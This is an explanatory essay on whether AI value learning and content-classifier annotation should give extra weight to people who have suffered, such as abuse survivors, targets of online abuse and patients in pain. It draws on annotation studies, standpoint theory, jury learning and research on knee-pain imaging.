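# Should AI value learning give special weight to testimony from those who have suffered most?

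## What it would mean to give sufferers' testimony special weight

Value learning means getting an AI system's aims from human judgments, choices or stated principles instead of writing them all out by hand. Chatbot developers rely on it heavily. They pay people to compare answers, then train the chatbot to give more of the kind those people preferred. Someone has to decide whom to ask and what to do when those people disagree. One possible rule gives extra weight to people who have lived through severe suffering, such as torture, abuse, extreme pain or deep depression, on the grounds that they know something about harm that others don't.

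People who have lived through a harm and people who study it can want different things from a chatbot. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots questions about technology in abusive relationships, such as spyware on a phone, a hijacked account or a hidden tracker. Two were general systems (GPT-4o and Claude 3.7) and two were products for victims of partner violence (Ruth and Aimee). Two of the researchers rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, checking them against guidance from support organisations. None of the researchers had experienced partner violence, though two had training in advocacy and worked with survivors. The raters often faulted the chatbots for omissions, such as failing to mention that spyware can survive a factory reset or that an abuser who loses access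 to an account may become more dangerous.

The researchers then asked 114 survivors how confident they would feel following such answers, and how difficult it would be. Most were fairly content, but survivors complained 71 times that an answer was overwhelming, and 41 of those complaints were about Ruth. The survivors gave Aimee the best average marks for both confidence and ease, but the expert raters had marked Aimee's answers unsafe 74% of the time, more often than any other chatbot's.

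The two groups conflict less than they appear to, because they answered different questions, and advice can be both easy to follow and dangerous. Survivors also raised the fear of escalation 72 times, so they were aware of the risk that worried the experts. Still, a developer has to choose what kind of answer to train the chatbot to give, and it is hard to include every warning in an answer that a frightened person can take in. Prakash and colleagues had settled part of the question of whose testimony counts, and for what, before they began. They held that only survivors could judge whether advice was usable, and they left safety to the experts.

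### How human judgments get into an AI system

The best-known method of training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks its simplest form into four steps. Annotators, the people who rate or compare a system's outputs, rank several possible answers by some criterion such as harmfulness. If more than one annotator ranked the same answers, the developers combine the rankings by majority vote or some other rule. They use the combined rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score answers no human has seen. Finally, they fine-tune the chatbot to produce more answers that score well.

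Suppose ten annotators compare a long and a short answer to a question about spyware. Seven prefer the long one, and the other three happen to be the only survivors of partner abuse in the pool. If the developers use a majority vote, the reward model learns that the long answer is better, and the survivors' preference has no effect. If they keep the proportions, the model learns that opinion split seven to three, but not who was on which side. Either way, what it learns also affects how it scores answers to many other questions. Developers can add a rule about whose judgment counts when they recruit annotators or combine the ratings, but it is mostly too late by the time they fine-tune the chatbot.

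Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. In others, a language model rates the responses by applying written principles that people have chosen, so the question of whom to ask applies to the choice of principles instead.

### What the annotators are there for

Whether annotators' experience of suffering matters depends on what they are supposed to contribute. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and thinks developers often confuse them.

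Under extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose developers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences. They chose annotators partly by how often they agreed with the developers' own labels, with 75% as a soft cut-off. On this understanding, a survivor who sees harm where the designers see none is doing the job badly. Past suffering is irrelevant unless the designers want the system to track real harm regardless of their own views. In that case they should pick people who can detect it, and the annotators' role has in effect changed from extension to evidence.

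An annotator who supplies evidence gives the developers a reason to change their minds. Developers should then choose annotators for what they know, and Coyne allows them to leave out people who lack the relevant knowledge. Having lived through something could well qualify someone, depending on what the developers want to know. A survivor may be unusually good at telling whether a piece of advice would get someone hurt. But if the developers want to know what the community as a whole finds offensive, they are running something like a poll, and counting each survivor several times would make the estimate worse.

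Annotators can also serve as an authority. Coyne compares them in this role to a small legislature, whose decisions bind the designers to some degree because of who the annotators are, whether or not their answers are right. He bases that standing on the designers' consent and on the annotators being a random or representative sample of the public. Special weight for sufferers undermines the second condition. A pool with ten times the normal share of torture survivors may be wiser about torture, but it isn't representative of the public.

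Coyne does accept that weighting by group membership may sometimes be right under both evidence and authority, and he notes the view that small minorities should have some influence even where their numbers would give them none. One could also argue from fairness, which he lists as a possible source of authority, that the people a chatbot's mistakes would hurt have more at stake than everyone else. That seems a decent argument, but it favours people at risk now. Someone who left a violent partner twenty years ago may have less at stake in the chatbot's next answer than someone who still lives with one and has so far suffered less.

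So the case for special weight seems strongest when annotators' judgments serve as evidence, and there it depends on whether sufferers know more about the particular thing being judged. Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing annotators for each. The abuse study did a version of this, with survivors alone judging usability and having no say on safety.

### Being included, sampled more, counted more, or given a veto

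"Special weight" can mean any rule that gives a group's judgments more influence than its share of the population would. At least four quite different policies fit that description.

The mildest form of special weight is to include sufferers at all, which often doesn't happen. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), a study of people who work on responsible AI, found that they affirmed the importance of survivors' experience, but few described any direct dealings with the people affected. If one person in a thousand has been through something, a random pool of 500 annotators has about a 61% chance of containing nobody who has. Guaranteeing even one of them a place in that pool gives the group more than its proportional share.

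Developers can go further and recruit more sufferers, or people close to them, than random sampling would. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of online abuse from Africa and the Levant, drew its annotators from civil-society groups in those regions, and all were native speakers. Recruiting this way selects for local knowledge and closeness to the problem, but it doesn't guarantee that a given annotator has been a target of abuse.

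They can also keep the same pool of people and count some ratings more than once. In a simple average, counting each of ten survivors five times gives the same result as finding fifty survivors with the same mix of answers. But anything unusual about the ten survivors' views then has the influence of fifty people.

Neither policy has to change anything under majority rule. If the survivors' share of the vote rises from 5% to 20%, they still lose whenever everyone else votes together against them. A developer could therefore announce a generous recruitment policy and end up with a chatbot that behaves exactly as before. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) make a related complaint in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, that voting and averaging can discard the judgments of the people who know most.

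A veto avoids that problem, because an objection from the favoured group settles the matter. *ALTO* used something close to this, with an expert in each language resolving disagreements between two ordinary annotators. But the experts had this role because of their experience in research on gendered disinformation, not because of anything they had suffered. A veto for sufferers would need a rule for when they disagree among themselves. In the study by Prakash and colleagues, survivors who rated the same answers agreed poorly about how usable the answers were. Letting any single survivor block an answer would also remove many answers that other survivors found helpful.

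### Description, comparison and prescription

A person who has suffered can describe what the suffering is like, say how much worse or better it is than other things, and say what somebody ought to do about it. Being an authority on one of these kinds of claim doesn't make them an authority on the others.

Chatbots that refuse to continue a conversation about someone's mental health are a useful example. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals about such refusals, many of which end by referring the user to a crisis line. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, the professionals' average rating was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64. These averages are weak evidence because the gap and the sample are small and the scenarios came largely from online complaints. The interviews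 that followed are more informative. One user said that 988, the American crisis line, had checked their location during a past contact, which felt like an invasion of privacy, and that a needless call can bring police to the door. The professionals mostly defended referral because they thought a chatbot was too unpredictable to handle a crisis itself.

When the user describes what the contact with the crisis line felt like, it is hard to see how a clinician could correct them. If the user then says that being sent to a crisis line is worse than getting a clumsy reply from the chatbot, they are making a comparison, which requires knowledge of both sides. Someone who has had a bad time with the crisis line, but has never had a chatbot make a crisis worse, knows only one of them. Saying that chatbots should stop giving out the number is a prescription, and to support it the user would need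 to know how many callers the line helps and what happens to people who get no referral. The user wouldn't learn this from suffering, and the clinician may not know it either.

Descriptions can still give us reason to reject a prescription, even when they can't supply a better one. One survivor in the abuse study read a chatbot's suggestion to take out a separate phone plan, and pointed out that this would be difficult with a spouse paying the bills and could start an argument about the reason for wanting one. The survivor could show that this advice might go wrong without having a theory of what victims in general should do.

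Annotation tasks tend to run the three kinds of claim together. An annotator asked only "is this harmful?" might report how they feel, compare this harm with others, or judge whether the system should be allowed to produce it. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, found that most annotators rated the harm to themselves lower than the harm to others. The gap was nearly a third as large among Black annotators as among White ones. Safety tasks don't usually separate the two judgments, so a survivor's rating of "harmful" might be a first-hand report or a guess about strangers, and a rule that multiplies survivors' ratings by five would give both the same extra weight.

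### Who has suffered most

Giving special weight to "those who have suffered most" involves several choices, including whether to favour people who are suffering now or people who suffered in the past. A user interviewed by Tang and colleagues was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later concluded that it "did the right thing". He also mentioned living ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, which not every user does. A developer who had asked him at the time would have recorded the opposite judgment. The later, calmer view may seem more trustworthy, and one of the abuse survivors wrote that the emotional strain might affect their ability to think clearly. But the later view comes from someone who is no longer in distress and who came out of it reasonably well.

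People also learn different things from being ill than from being wronged. Someone with a painful disease learns about the pain, the treatments and perhaps the doctors. A victim of abuse learns about the abuser's behaviour as well, including what sets it off. Victims of a wrong may have a further claim to be heard because of what others did to them, even if they learned nothing useful from it.

Special weight would also require a way to establish how severely people had suffered. Prakash and colleagues screened 1,133 people with questions that avoided naming partner abuse, so as not to prompt the answer, and identified 141 survivors from their own accounts. This separated survivors from the others but did not rank them by how much they had been harmed. Requiring a diagnosis or a police record would distort the selection by excluding people whose doctors did not believe them or who never went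 to the police. Self-report would exclude fewer people, but once extra influence or paid work depends on a history of suffering, some people will have a reason to claim one falsely.

Group membership is easier for developers to check than severe suffering, but *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it is a good substitute. The study recruited 104 annotators to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender, half of them screened for relevant lived experience. The screening was coarse enough that being a woman qualified someone for the posts about gender and sexuality. Seven of the 52 people recruited as lacking the experience said they had it. The annotators with lived experience found the posts more relevant to themselves, but their harm ratings did not differ detectably from the others'. Asking annotators to talk about their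 own background before they started raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale and made annotators disagree more. The study was small, used invented posts, and selected for identity more than for severity, so it provides little evidence about people who have suffered terribly. It does suggest that answers on a recruitment form are a poor way to identify them.

Even people who share a condition can read the same words differently. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) compared disabled people in India and the United States and found that the Indian participants rated comments as more ableist (prejudiced against disabled people). But in the subtler comments, the Americans noticed belittling undertones while the Indians often saw a sincere attempt to encourage. The instruction to "ask disabled people" is therefore incomplete. Asking experts instead has the same problem.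 *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable agreement on whether AI answers about mental health were therapeutically appropriate.

### Reasons for and against

There are three main arguments for special weight. The first is standpoint theory, which in Fazelpour and Fleisher's account holds that people who have reflected together on a form of oppression and resisted it can learn things about it that others miss. The second appeals to epistemic injustice, the wrong of discounting someone as a knower (*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, 2025), and holds that extra weight would make up for credibility that sufferers unfairly lose. For example, an American eating-disorder charity first called a woman's complaint about its chatbot a lie, then deleted the accusation once she sent screenshots,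 according to Fortune (2023). The third is that if some experiences are transformative, teaching what nobody could have known beforehand, then people who haven't had them are partly guessing when they judge how bad those experiences are.

However, suffering may distort judgment while it lasts, and people's feelings and standards adapt afterwards, so their testimony depends on when they are asked. The testimony is also subject to selection bias, because developers can hear only from people who survived, can be found and are willing to talk. The worst-off may be missing from all three groups.

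## Online abuse: labels from people who have been its targets

Social media companies use classifiers, programs that score how abusive a comment is, to decide which comments to hide or send to a moderator. Developers usually train these classifiers on ratings from paid annotators. Online abuse is a convenient case for testing whether people who have suffered something judge it differently, because many people have been targets and researchers can show them the same kinds of comments as everyone else.

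*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports how 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. The sample favoured comments that people were likely to disagree about. Each participant rated at least 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and each comment got five ratings. Participants then said whether they had ever seen comments like these (77% had) and whether they had ever been the target of such comments (29% had).

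The researchers then estimated how each trait changed the odds that someone would rate a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. Having been a target multiplied the odds by 1.483. People who had witnessed toxic comments were less likely to give that rating, with their odds multiplied by 0.780.

The two figures should be read together, because anyone who has received an abusive comment has also seen one. Suppose someone who has neither seen nor received abuse would rate 30% of the comments toxic. If the two effects multiply, as they do in the model, an otherwise identical person who has only seen abuse aimed at others would rate 25% toxic, and one who has also received abuse would rate 33% toxic. So targets differ noticeably from bystanders, but only slightly from people with no exposure.

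### Better detection or a lower threshold

One explanation is that targets are better at recognising abuse. One comment suggested storing people in an unventilated room with hoses running from a car's exhaust pipe. The comment contains no insult or swearword, and Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored it much lower than the participants did. Someone who has received veiled threats might recognise one sooner than others. Kumar and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ+ participants, whose odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.644 times those of other participants, may notice language and biases that other people miss.

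Targets might also notice the same things as everyone else but object sooner. The researchers' explanation is closer to this. They think targets may empathise with the people a comment could hurt and so take a stronger stance. They suggest that witnesses may compare each new comment with the worst they have seen and excuse the milder ones, and they warn that witnesses may become desensitised. But a witness who has seen real death threats could be right that a rude joke is fairly harmless.

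Better detection should raise ratings mainly for comments that really are abusive, whereas a lower threshold should raise them for all comments, including borderline ones that most people would let pass. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need some comments whose status they knew independently of anyone's rating, such as threats that the sender later acted on, and Kumar and colleagues had none.

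Participants who found a comment toxic were asked what sort of abuse it was. Targets had 1.592 times the odds of calling it a threat, but only 1.156 times the odds of calling it an attack on someone's identity. Participants who said religion was very important to them showed the same pattern even more strongly, at 1.878 for threats and 1.305 for identity attacks, so the targets' result may not reflect a particular skill at spotting threats.

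The effect of religion on ratings makes it harder to treat the targets' ratings as insight. Very religious raters had 1.840 times the odds of rating a comment toxic, compared with raters for whom religion was not important. Even those who called religion "somewhat important" had 1.572 times the odds, a larger effect than having been a target. If a higher rating were itself a sign of knowing more about abuse, developers should give extra weight to religious people before they give it to targets, and I doubt many people would accept that.

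The devout may have different standards, about swearing for instance, rather than better information. But the same could be true of targets, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which group it is true of.

The survey's measure of experience is also flawed, because participants were asked whether they had been targets only after they had rated the comments, and the question referred to comments "similar to the ones you reviewed". Participants who had just judged comments to be vicious may have been more likely to remember being targets, and those who had dismissed the comments may not have counted similar messages as abuse. Either effect would link experience to higher ratings even if experience had no effect on judgment. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the rating may have influenced the answers. The question also grouped people who had received a single insult with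 people who had endured months of threats, so the result provides little evidence about those who have suffered most.

Munir and colleagues asked about experience before the rating and detected no difference. But their study was small enough to miss an effect as large as the one Kumar and colleagues report, so the two results don't really conflict.

A real difference between groups may still be of little use for predicting what a particular person will object to. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the score at which Perspective would filter out a comment and compared the results with what each participant wanted to see. A single cut-off for everyone was right 37% of the time, and a separate cut-off for each person was right 68%. Using one cut-off for LGBTQ+ participants and another for everyone else did not improve accuracy, although being LGBTQ+ had one of the largest effects on ratings. The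 researchers did not try separate cut-offs for people who had been targets of abuse.

### What standpoint theory claims

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and sociologists developed from the 1970s onwards, gives a reason to expect insight from disadvantaged people and also explains why many of them might lack it. Fazelpour and Fleisher summarise the theory in three theses.

The situated knowledge thesis holds that what people can know depends on their history and social circumstances. Nancy Hartsock, who adapted Marx's ideas about class, argued that the division of labour between the sexes gave feminists a particular vantage point on male supremacy. Patricia Hill Collins wrote of the "outsider within", a perspective she thought was available to Black women.

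According to the achievement thesis, people gain a standpoint only by working together to examine how their social position has shaped their experiences and to resist the forces that keep them in it. Alison Wylie describes the result as a critical consciousness of one's social position and the difference it makes to what one knows.

The epistemic advantage thesis is the further claim that people who have achieved a standpoint understand certain subjects better than others do. Sandra Harding argued that research which starts from marginalised lives produces knowledge that is less partial and less distorted. Most standpoint theorists limit the claim to particular subjects, so a standpoint on sexism, for example, does not give special insight into chemistry.

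The theory also applies to groups that aren't defined by race or gender. *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* (Milanovich, 2025) gives the example of night workers, who face many of the same obstacles in Seattle as in Kansas City and learn similar things from them. Targets of online abuse could be another such group. They may have little else in common, but many will have learned what happens when they block someone, report a message or answer back.

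### Whether suffering is enough

The achievement thesis implies that a person who has suffered alone, and never examined the experience with others, does not have a standpoint, though they may still know something useful. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, distinguishes between the advantage of a social position and what she calls the privilege of a standpoint. Someone has an advantage on a question if they have more of the relevant evidence or reason better with it, as a diner who has looked at the bill has an advantage over a friend who is guessing. Oppressed people often have more evidence about oppression because it happens to them. They may also develop a habit of noticing it, and they have to anticipate how more powerful people will see things.

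Toole thinks a standpoint requires consciousness-raising, in which people meet, find what their experiences have in common and work out why. She compares this to professional training. A patient may attribute a racing heart and a flushed face to panic attacks, while a doctor reading the patient's file suspects high blood pressure. People who have learned the concept of colorism (prejudice in favour of lighter skin) may likewise notice which Black actresses get magazine covers, while other readers would miss the pattern. On her account, outsiders can go through consciousness-raising too, so belonging to the oppressed group is neither necessary nor sufficient for a standpoint.

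The comparison helps explain why reflection might improve someone's judgment, but it has an important weakness. A blood pressure reading can show that the doctor was wrong, but no test that simple can settle a disagreement between someone who sees harassment and someone who sees harmless flirtation. Without such a test, a group could train its members to make mistakes. Toole herself says it is difficult to specify what a standpoint is and to identify who has achieved one.

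The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, whose argument Milanovich presents and opposes, thinks the achievement thesis does more harm than good. He worries that achieving a standpoint comes to mean agreeing with "what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". He would define a group's standpoint as whatever would win a majority vote among its members. He supports this with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a large group can be very reliable even if its members aren't. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

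Milanovich objects that oppressed people can absorb false beliefs about themselves and about other groups. When they do, the theorem works in reverse. If false beliefs leave each of the same 101 people with only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. This could easily happen with online abuse. People who are insulted every day may come to see insults as a normal thing to put up with online, and a poll of targets would reproduce that belief.

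But talking things over with others does not always help. Milanovich cites the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's example of a woman in rural India who has come to believe, after talking with her community, that her partner's violence is normal. A defender of the achievement thesis has to say that this conversation did not produce a standpoint because it was not critical enough. Somebody then has to judge which conversations are critical enough, and in AI development that would probably be the developer, who is the kind of outsider Bright worries about. Milanovich answers that a standpoint is always open to revision and fails if it doesn't fit the group's experience. That makes dogmatism less likely, but it doesn't give a developer a way to choose between two groups of targets who have both reflected and still disagree.

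Many practical questions can be answered without settling this. Milanovich discusses a case of Toole's in which a college surveys its students about access to a building. Elsabeth, who uses a wheelchair, says the building is not accessible to disabled people and suggests specific improvements. Another student, Janie, says things seem fine to her. Milanovich argues that Elsabeth can give these answers without a standpoint, just from moving through the building. A standpoint might help her see that the shame she feels comes from other people's attitudes, or that trans students share her need for safe bathrooms. Similarly, a target of abuse could tell a developer which messages were frightening without a theory of abuse, but might need one to say what a platform should do about them.

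Kumar and colleagues asked participants separate questions about how toxic they personally found each comment, whether they would want to see it and whether the platform should allow it. Nearly a third of participants would not have removed any comment, including some who had rated at least one "extremely toxic". The researchers modelled how participants' traits affected their toxicity ratings but not their decisions about removal, so the results don't show whether targets of abuse want platforms to remove more comments than other people do.

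### Outsiders who learn, and people who are not in the room

In *That's Above My Paygrade*, Tilton (2024) grants that people in dominant positions start at a disadvantage, but argues that they can overcome it with enough work, so that men can achieve feminist standpoints and white people can achieve Black feminist ones. If only the oppressed could achieve a standpoint, developers who had not been targets of abuse would have little choice but to defer to those who had.

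Standpoint theorists disagree about whether outsiders can reach a marginalised group's standpoint. According to Tilton, Collins held that the Black feminist standpoint is unavailable to others, and Hartsock's writing suggests that rulers similarly cannot reach the standpoint of the ruled. Harding explicitly denied that outsiders are excluded, and Wylie did not discuss the question. Tilton thinks the pessimistic view follows from two claims that many people find attractive: that only the marginalised can achieve the relevant standpoint, and that people without it are bound to miss important things. She gives up the first claim.

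Tilton's reasons are partly political. She thinks the pessimistic view gives privileged people an excuse for ignorance and silence. Her main example is the philosopher Kate Manne, whose book about how misogyny works concentrated on straight, white, cisgender women on the grounds that Manne would inevitably make a mess of going further. An AI company could hire some survivors to rate outputs and use the same excuse for not trying to understand the abuse. If Tilton is right, special weight should go to people who have learned about the abuse in question. Targets are more likely to be among them, but a moderator who has spent years working with targets might also qualify.

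Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes a different complaint, that deference favours whoever happens to be present. In a passage from 2022 that Milanovich quotes, he writes that "the rooms we don't enter" might teach us more "than anything said inside". The survey by Kumar and colleagues shows how this can happen with annotators. They recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, accepted only workers with an approval rating of at least 95%, and paid a dollar for a task that typically took 13 minutes. They also warned people beforehand that the comments might hurt them or bring back bad memories, and that they could leave. The warning was plainly right, but it gave the people abuse had hurt most a good reason not to take part. Anyone abuse had driven off the internet could not have taken part at all. Giving extra weight to the targets who remained would not have made up for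 these absences, and might have hidden them.

### Finding annotators who have a standpoint

Fazelpour and Fleisher apply the achievement thesis to annotation. Suppose a developer finds that most annotators keep outvoting the few who understand a certain kind of hate speech. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that recruiting more people from the group under attack won't solve this if the new recruits have never had the chance to develop a standpoint. The developer would still miss the abuse, but would wrongly believe the problem was solved. They add that treating every member of a group as an expert on its oppression is a kind of stereotyping.

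They recommend working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups, where people are more likely to have thought about the issue together. This seems better than a tick-box on a recruitment form. But people who join advocacy groups probably differ from other targets in their politics and in how much they want platforms to remove. Bright would presumably object that a developer who recruited this way had presented activists' views as the views of abused people in general. A developer could recruit both kinds of target and compare their answers, which would at least show how much the choice of group affects the results.

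Fazelpour and Fleisher also object to having annotators work alone. They imagine an evaluator who spots a privacy risk because she knows of other data that someone could combine with the system's output. Her rating will look like an eccentric outlier unless she can explain it to the others, who may then realise that they missed something.

### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets developers choose whose judgments a classifier follows. The system was trained on the ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected. An ordinary classifier learns one combined rating for each comment, whereas this one learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment that nobody has rated yet, using the comment's text, the annotator's past ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to.

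The developer then specifies who should sit in each seat of a jury, usually of twelve, such as a Black woman or a conservative man. The system randomly picks annotators who fit each description, predicts their ratings and takes the average. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same make-up and uses the median result, so that a few unusual jurors don't decide the outcome. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would have reversed the decision.

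Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is at least 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the system predicts that targets of abuse would rate it 1.4 and everyone else 0.9. A jury of 12 with two targets would average 0.98 and let the comment through, while a jury with three would average 1.03 and flag it. The developer can see that changing one seat changes the decision.

The full system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version that was told which groups people belonged to, but not who they were, was off by 0.81. Group membership alone therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, which fits Fazelpour and Fleisher's warning about treating groups as if their members all thought alike.

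Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of annotators and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. On average, they changed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly about comments on which annotators were already more divided. The choice of jurors may not account for all of these changes, because the new system predicts ratings differently from the ordinary classifier even when the mix of annotators stays the same.

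The moderators chose jurors by gender, race and politics because those were the options the researchers gave them. Several said they gave more seats to groups with relevant experience, or to the groups that the sample comments attacked, so they seem to have used identity as a stand-in for having been a target. Kumar and colleagues had asked participants directly whether they had been targets, so a jury with seats reserved for targets should be possible, but Gordon and colleagues did not test one. Many other datasets of ratings could not support such a jury, because they record traits such as age, gender and nationality but not people's experiences.

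A change in 13.6% of decisions shows that the choice of jurors can matter, but not that the new decisions are better. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a developer who picked racist jurors would get a racist classifier. The jurors also never deliberate, because the system uses a few earlier ratings to predict what each would say alone. Giving targets more seats therefore doesn't provide the collective reflection that standpoint theorists think turns experience into understanding.

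### Asking annotators for their reasons

Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest that annotators explain their ratings. Developers could then give less weight to a judgment that rests on a mistake, and have more confidence in a conclusion that several people reached from different evidence. This would let a target's testimony count for more because of what the target knows, without anyone having to decide how much they have suffered.

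In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried a method of this kind, which they call reflexive annotating. They asked 30 online workers to describe their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and how these had affected their lives. The workers then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a job and one for a beauty product, marked the passages that had influenced their ratings and explained how their background had shaped their reading. Five also gave interviews.

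Some workers noticed things they had first missed. One called the job advertisement "very fair", then realised that its demand for native English speakers would exclude people fluent in English as a second language. Others relied on imagination. A man who had never experienced discrimination in hiring said he could easily put himself in the place of someone who had. This is roughly what Tilton would hope for, though the man may have overestimated how easy it was.

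The beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One Black woman wrote that the phrase made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. Another thought the advertisement presented non-white skin as inferior. A form that recorded only race and gender would have treated the two women as interchangeable. Many standpoint theorists would say that the second woman understood something about the advertisement that the first did not. Bright could reply that this disqualifies the first woman for giving the wrong answer. A developer who reads their explanations can at least see that the first woman was reporting a feeling and the second was making a claim about what the advertisement implied.

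The study was too small to show that reflection makes ratings more accurate, and it had no comparison group. It also concerned fairness in advertisements, which is very different from threats and harassment. The workers reflected alone, so this was not consciousness-raising in Toole's sense. Developers also should not expect reflection to increase agreement, since talking about their backgrounds made Munir and colleagues' annotators disagree more.

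Explaining a rating also takes time and can be painful. Workers in Arzberger and colleagues' study spent an average of 32 minutes on two short texts. One man said that revisiting childhood memories could be "a little bit emotional", and a woman was reluctant to share personal details until she was reassured about her privacy. Some workers gave answers as brief as "Women", which the researchers interpret as choosing not to put in more effort or emotion, although workers paid by the task may also have been in a hurry. If the study had used abuse instead of advertisements, the workers with the worst memories would have had the most reason to hold back. Arzberger and colleagues suggest keeping the method for high-stakes or contested cases. A developer could also make the explanation optional, so that targets who don't want to relive what happened can still give a rating.

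## Pain in medicine: patients' reports against doctors' assessments

Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether targets of abuse were better judges or just stricter ones, because they had no measure of abuse apart from people's ratings. Researchers who study knee pain can partly avoid this problem. Nobody can measure pain directly, but they can X-ray the knee and check whether something in the image matches the patient's report better than the doctor's assessment does.

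In the United States, Black people with knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint gradually breaks down, report much more pain than White people whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Stress or isolation might make the same damage hurt more, or Black patients might have damage that radiologists' grades miss. Which explanation is right matters for treatment, because surgery can only help with causes inside the knee.

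### Training on patients' pain scores

In 2021 a team led by the computer scientist Emma Pierson published a test of these explanations in Nature Medicine. Other researchers had used algorithms to detect unfair treatment, but according to *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical paper that takes the study as its main case, Pierson's study was new because the team built an algorithm specifically to remedy a disparity.

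The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a government-funded project that followed Americans aged 45 to 79 who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Radiologists graded the knees of 4,172 patients from 0 to 4, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago with White British patients. The patients also reported how much each knee hurt during everyday movements, and their answers were scored from 0 (worst pain) to 100 (no pain). Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than the others on average. Among patients with the same X-ray grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for only 9% of the original gap.

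The team then trained a neural network on about 25,000 of the X-rays, mainly to predict the pain score that the patient had reported for each knee. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features the radiologists had recorded, so the doctors' judgments still played a part. The researchers tested the network on 1,295 patients whose X-rays it had not seen. Adjusting for the pain it predicted reduced the racial difference to 6.1 points. The predictions accounted for 43% of the gap, 4.7 times as much as the grades did.

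The network's only input was the image. National Academies slides about the study conclude that if an image of the knee predicts pain, the pain is in the knee and not in the patient's head. That slightly overstates the result, since the network explained less than half of the gap, but patients' reports evidently contained information about their knees that the radiologists' grades left out.

The researchers did not give Black patients' reports any extra weight in training, but including those patients made a difference. A network retrained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, while networks trained on mixed groups of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. The study therefore supports including people whose pain doctors have misjudged, and asking them about it, but it did not test whether their answers should count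 for more than other patients'.

Asking patients about their pain takes some effort. According to the same slides, every hospital's system has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with patients' accounts of their pain are much harder to find. A developer who uses whatever data is available will therefore usually train on the doctors' assessments.

The choice of damage measure could affect who gets a knee replacement. The team simulated a rule that made a knee eligible for surgery if it had both severe pain and severe damage. Measuring damage with the network instead of the grades, while keeping the total number of knees rated severely damaged the same, raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The team could not check whether the newly eligible patients would have benefited from surgery, and the patients' pain scores don't show that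 either.

### Doubts and follow-up work

Even the network predicted individual pain poorly, explaining 16% of the variation between knees, compared with 10% for the grades. Its results support Black patients' reports as a group but don't show that any one report is accurate. The unexplained part of the gap isn't necessarily exaggeration, because pain can have real causes that don't appear on an X-ray. A hospital that used the network to check whether patients were telling the truth could therefore wrongly disbelieve them.

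Pierson's network may also have learned from irrelevant patterns, as image models often do. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which researchers used the same collection of knee X-rays to "predict" with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Pierson's team checked for this kind of error. Their network still predicted pain among patients of the same race or income level, and they found no sign that it relied on flaws in the images or on one recruitment site. But they could not identify which features of the knee it was using.

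Later work offers some clues. Sun (2026) reports that models using features of X-rays can forecast whether knee pain will get worse. In *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to infer cartilage and meniscus damage that doctors normally look for with MRI. Pierson's network may have picked up some of the same damage. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the racial gap persisted among patients with MRI scans even when Pierson's team adjusted for radiologists' readings of those scans.

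Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, examined the records of 33,553 patients at a large American health system and sorted those with pain scores into three groups. One group had only moderate damage on X-ray but rated their pain at about 8 out of 10, and 54% were Black. Another had the worst X-rays but rated their pain at about 4, and 29% were Black. The high-pain group got knee replacements at a rate 27% lower than the group with the worst X-rays, even after adjustment for X-ray grade, age, sex and race. White patients got them at a rate 50% higher than Black patients.

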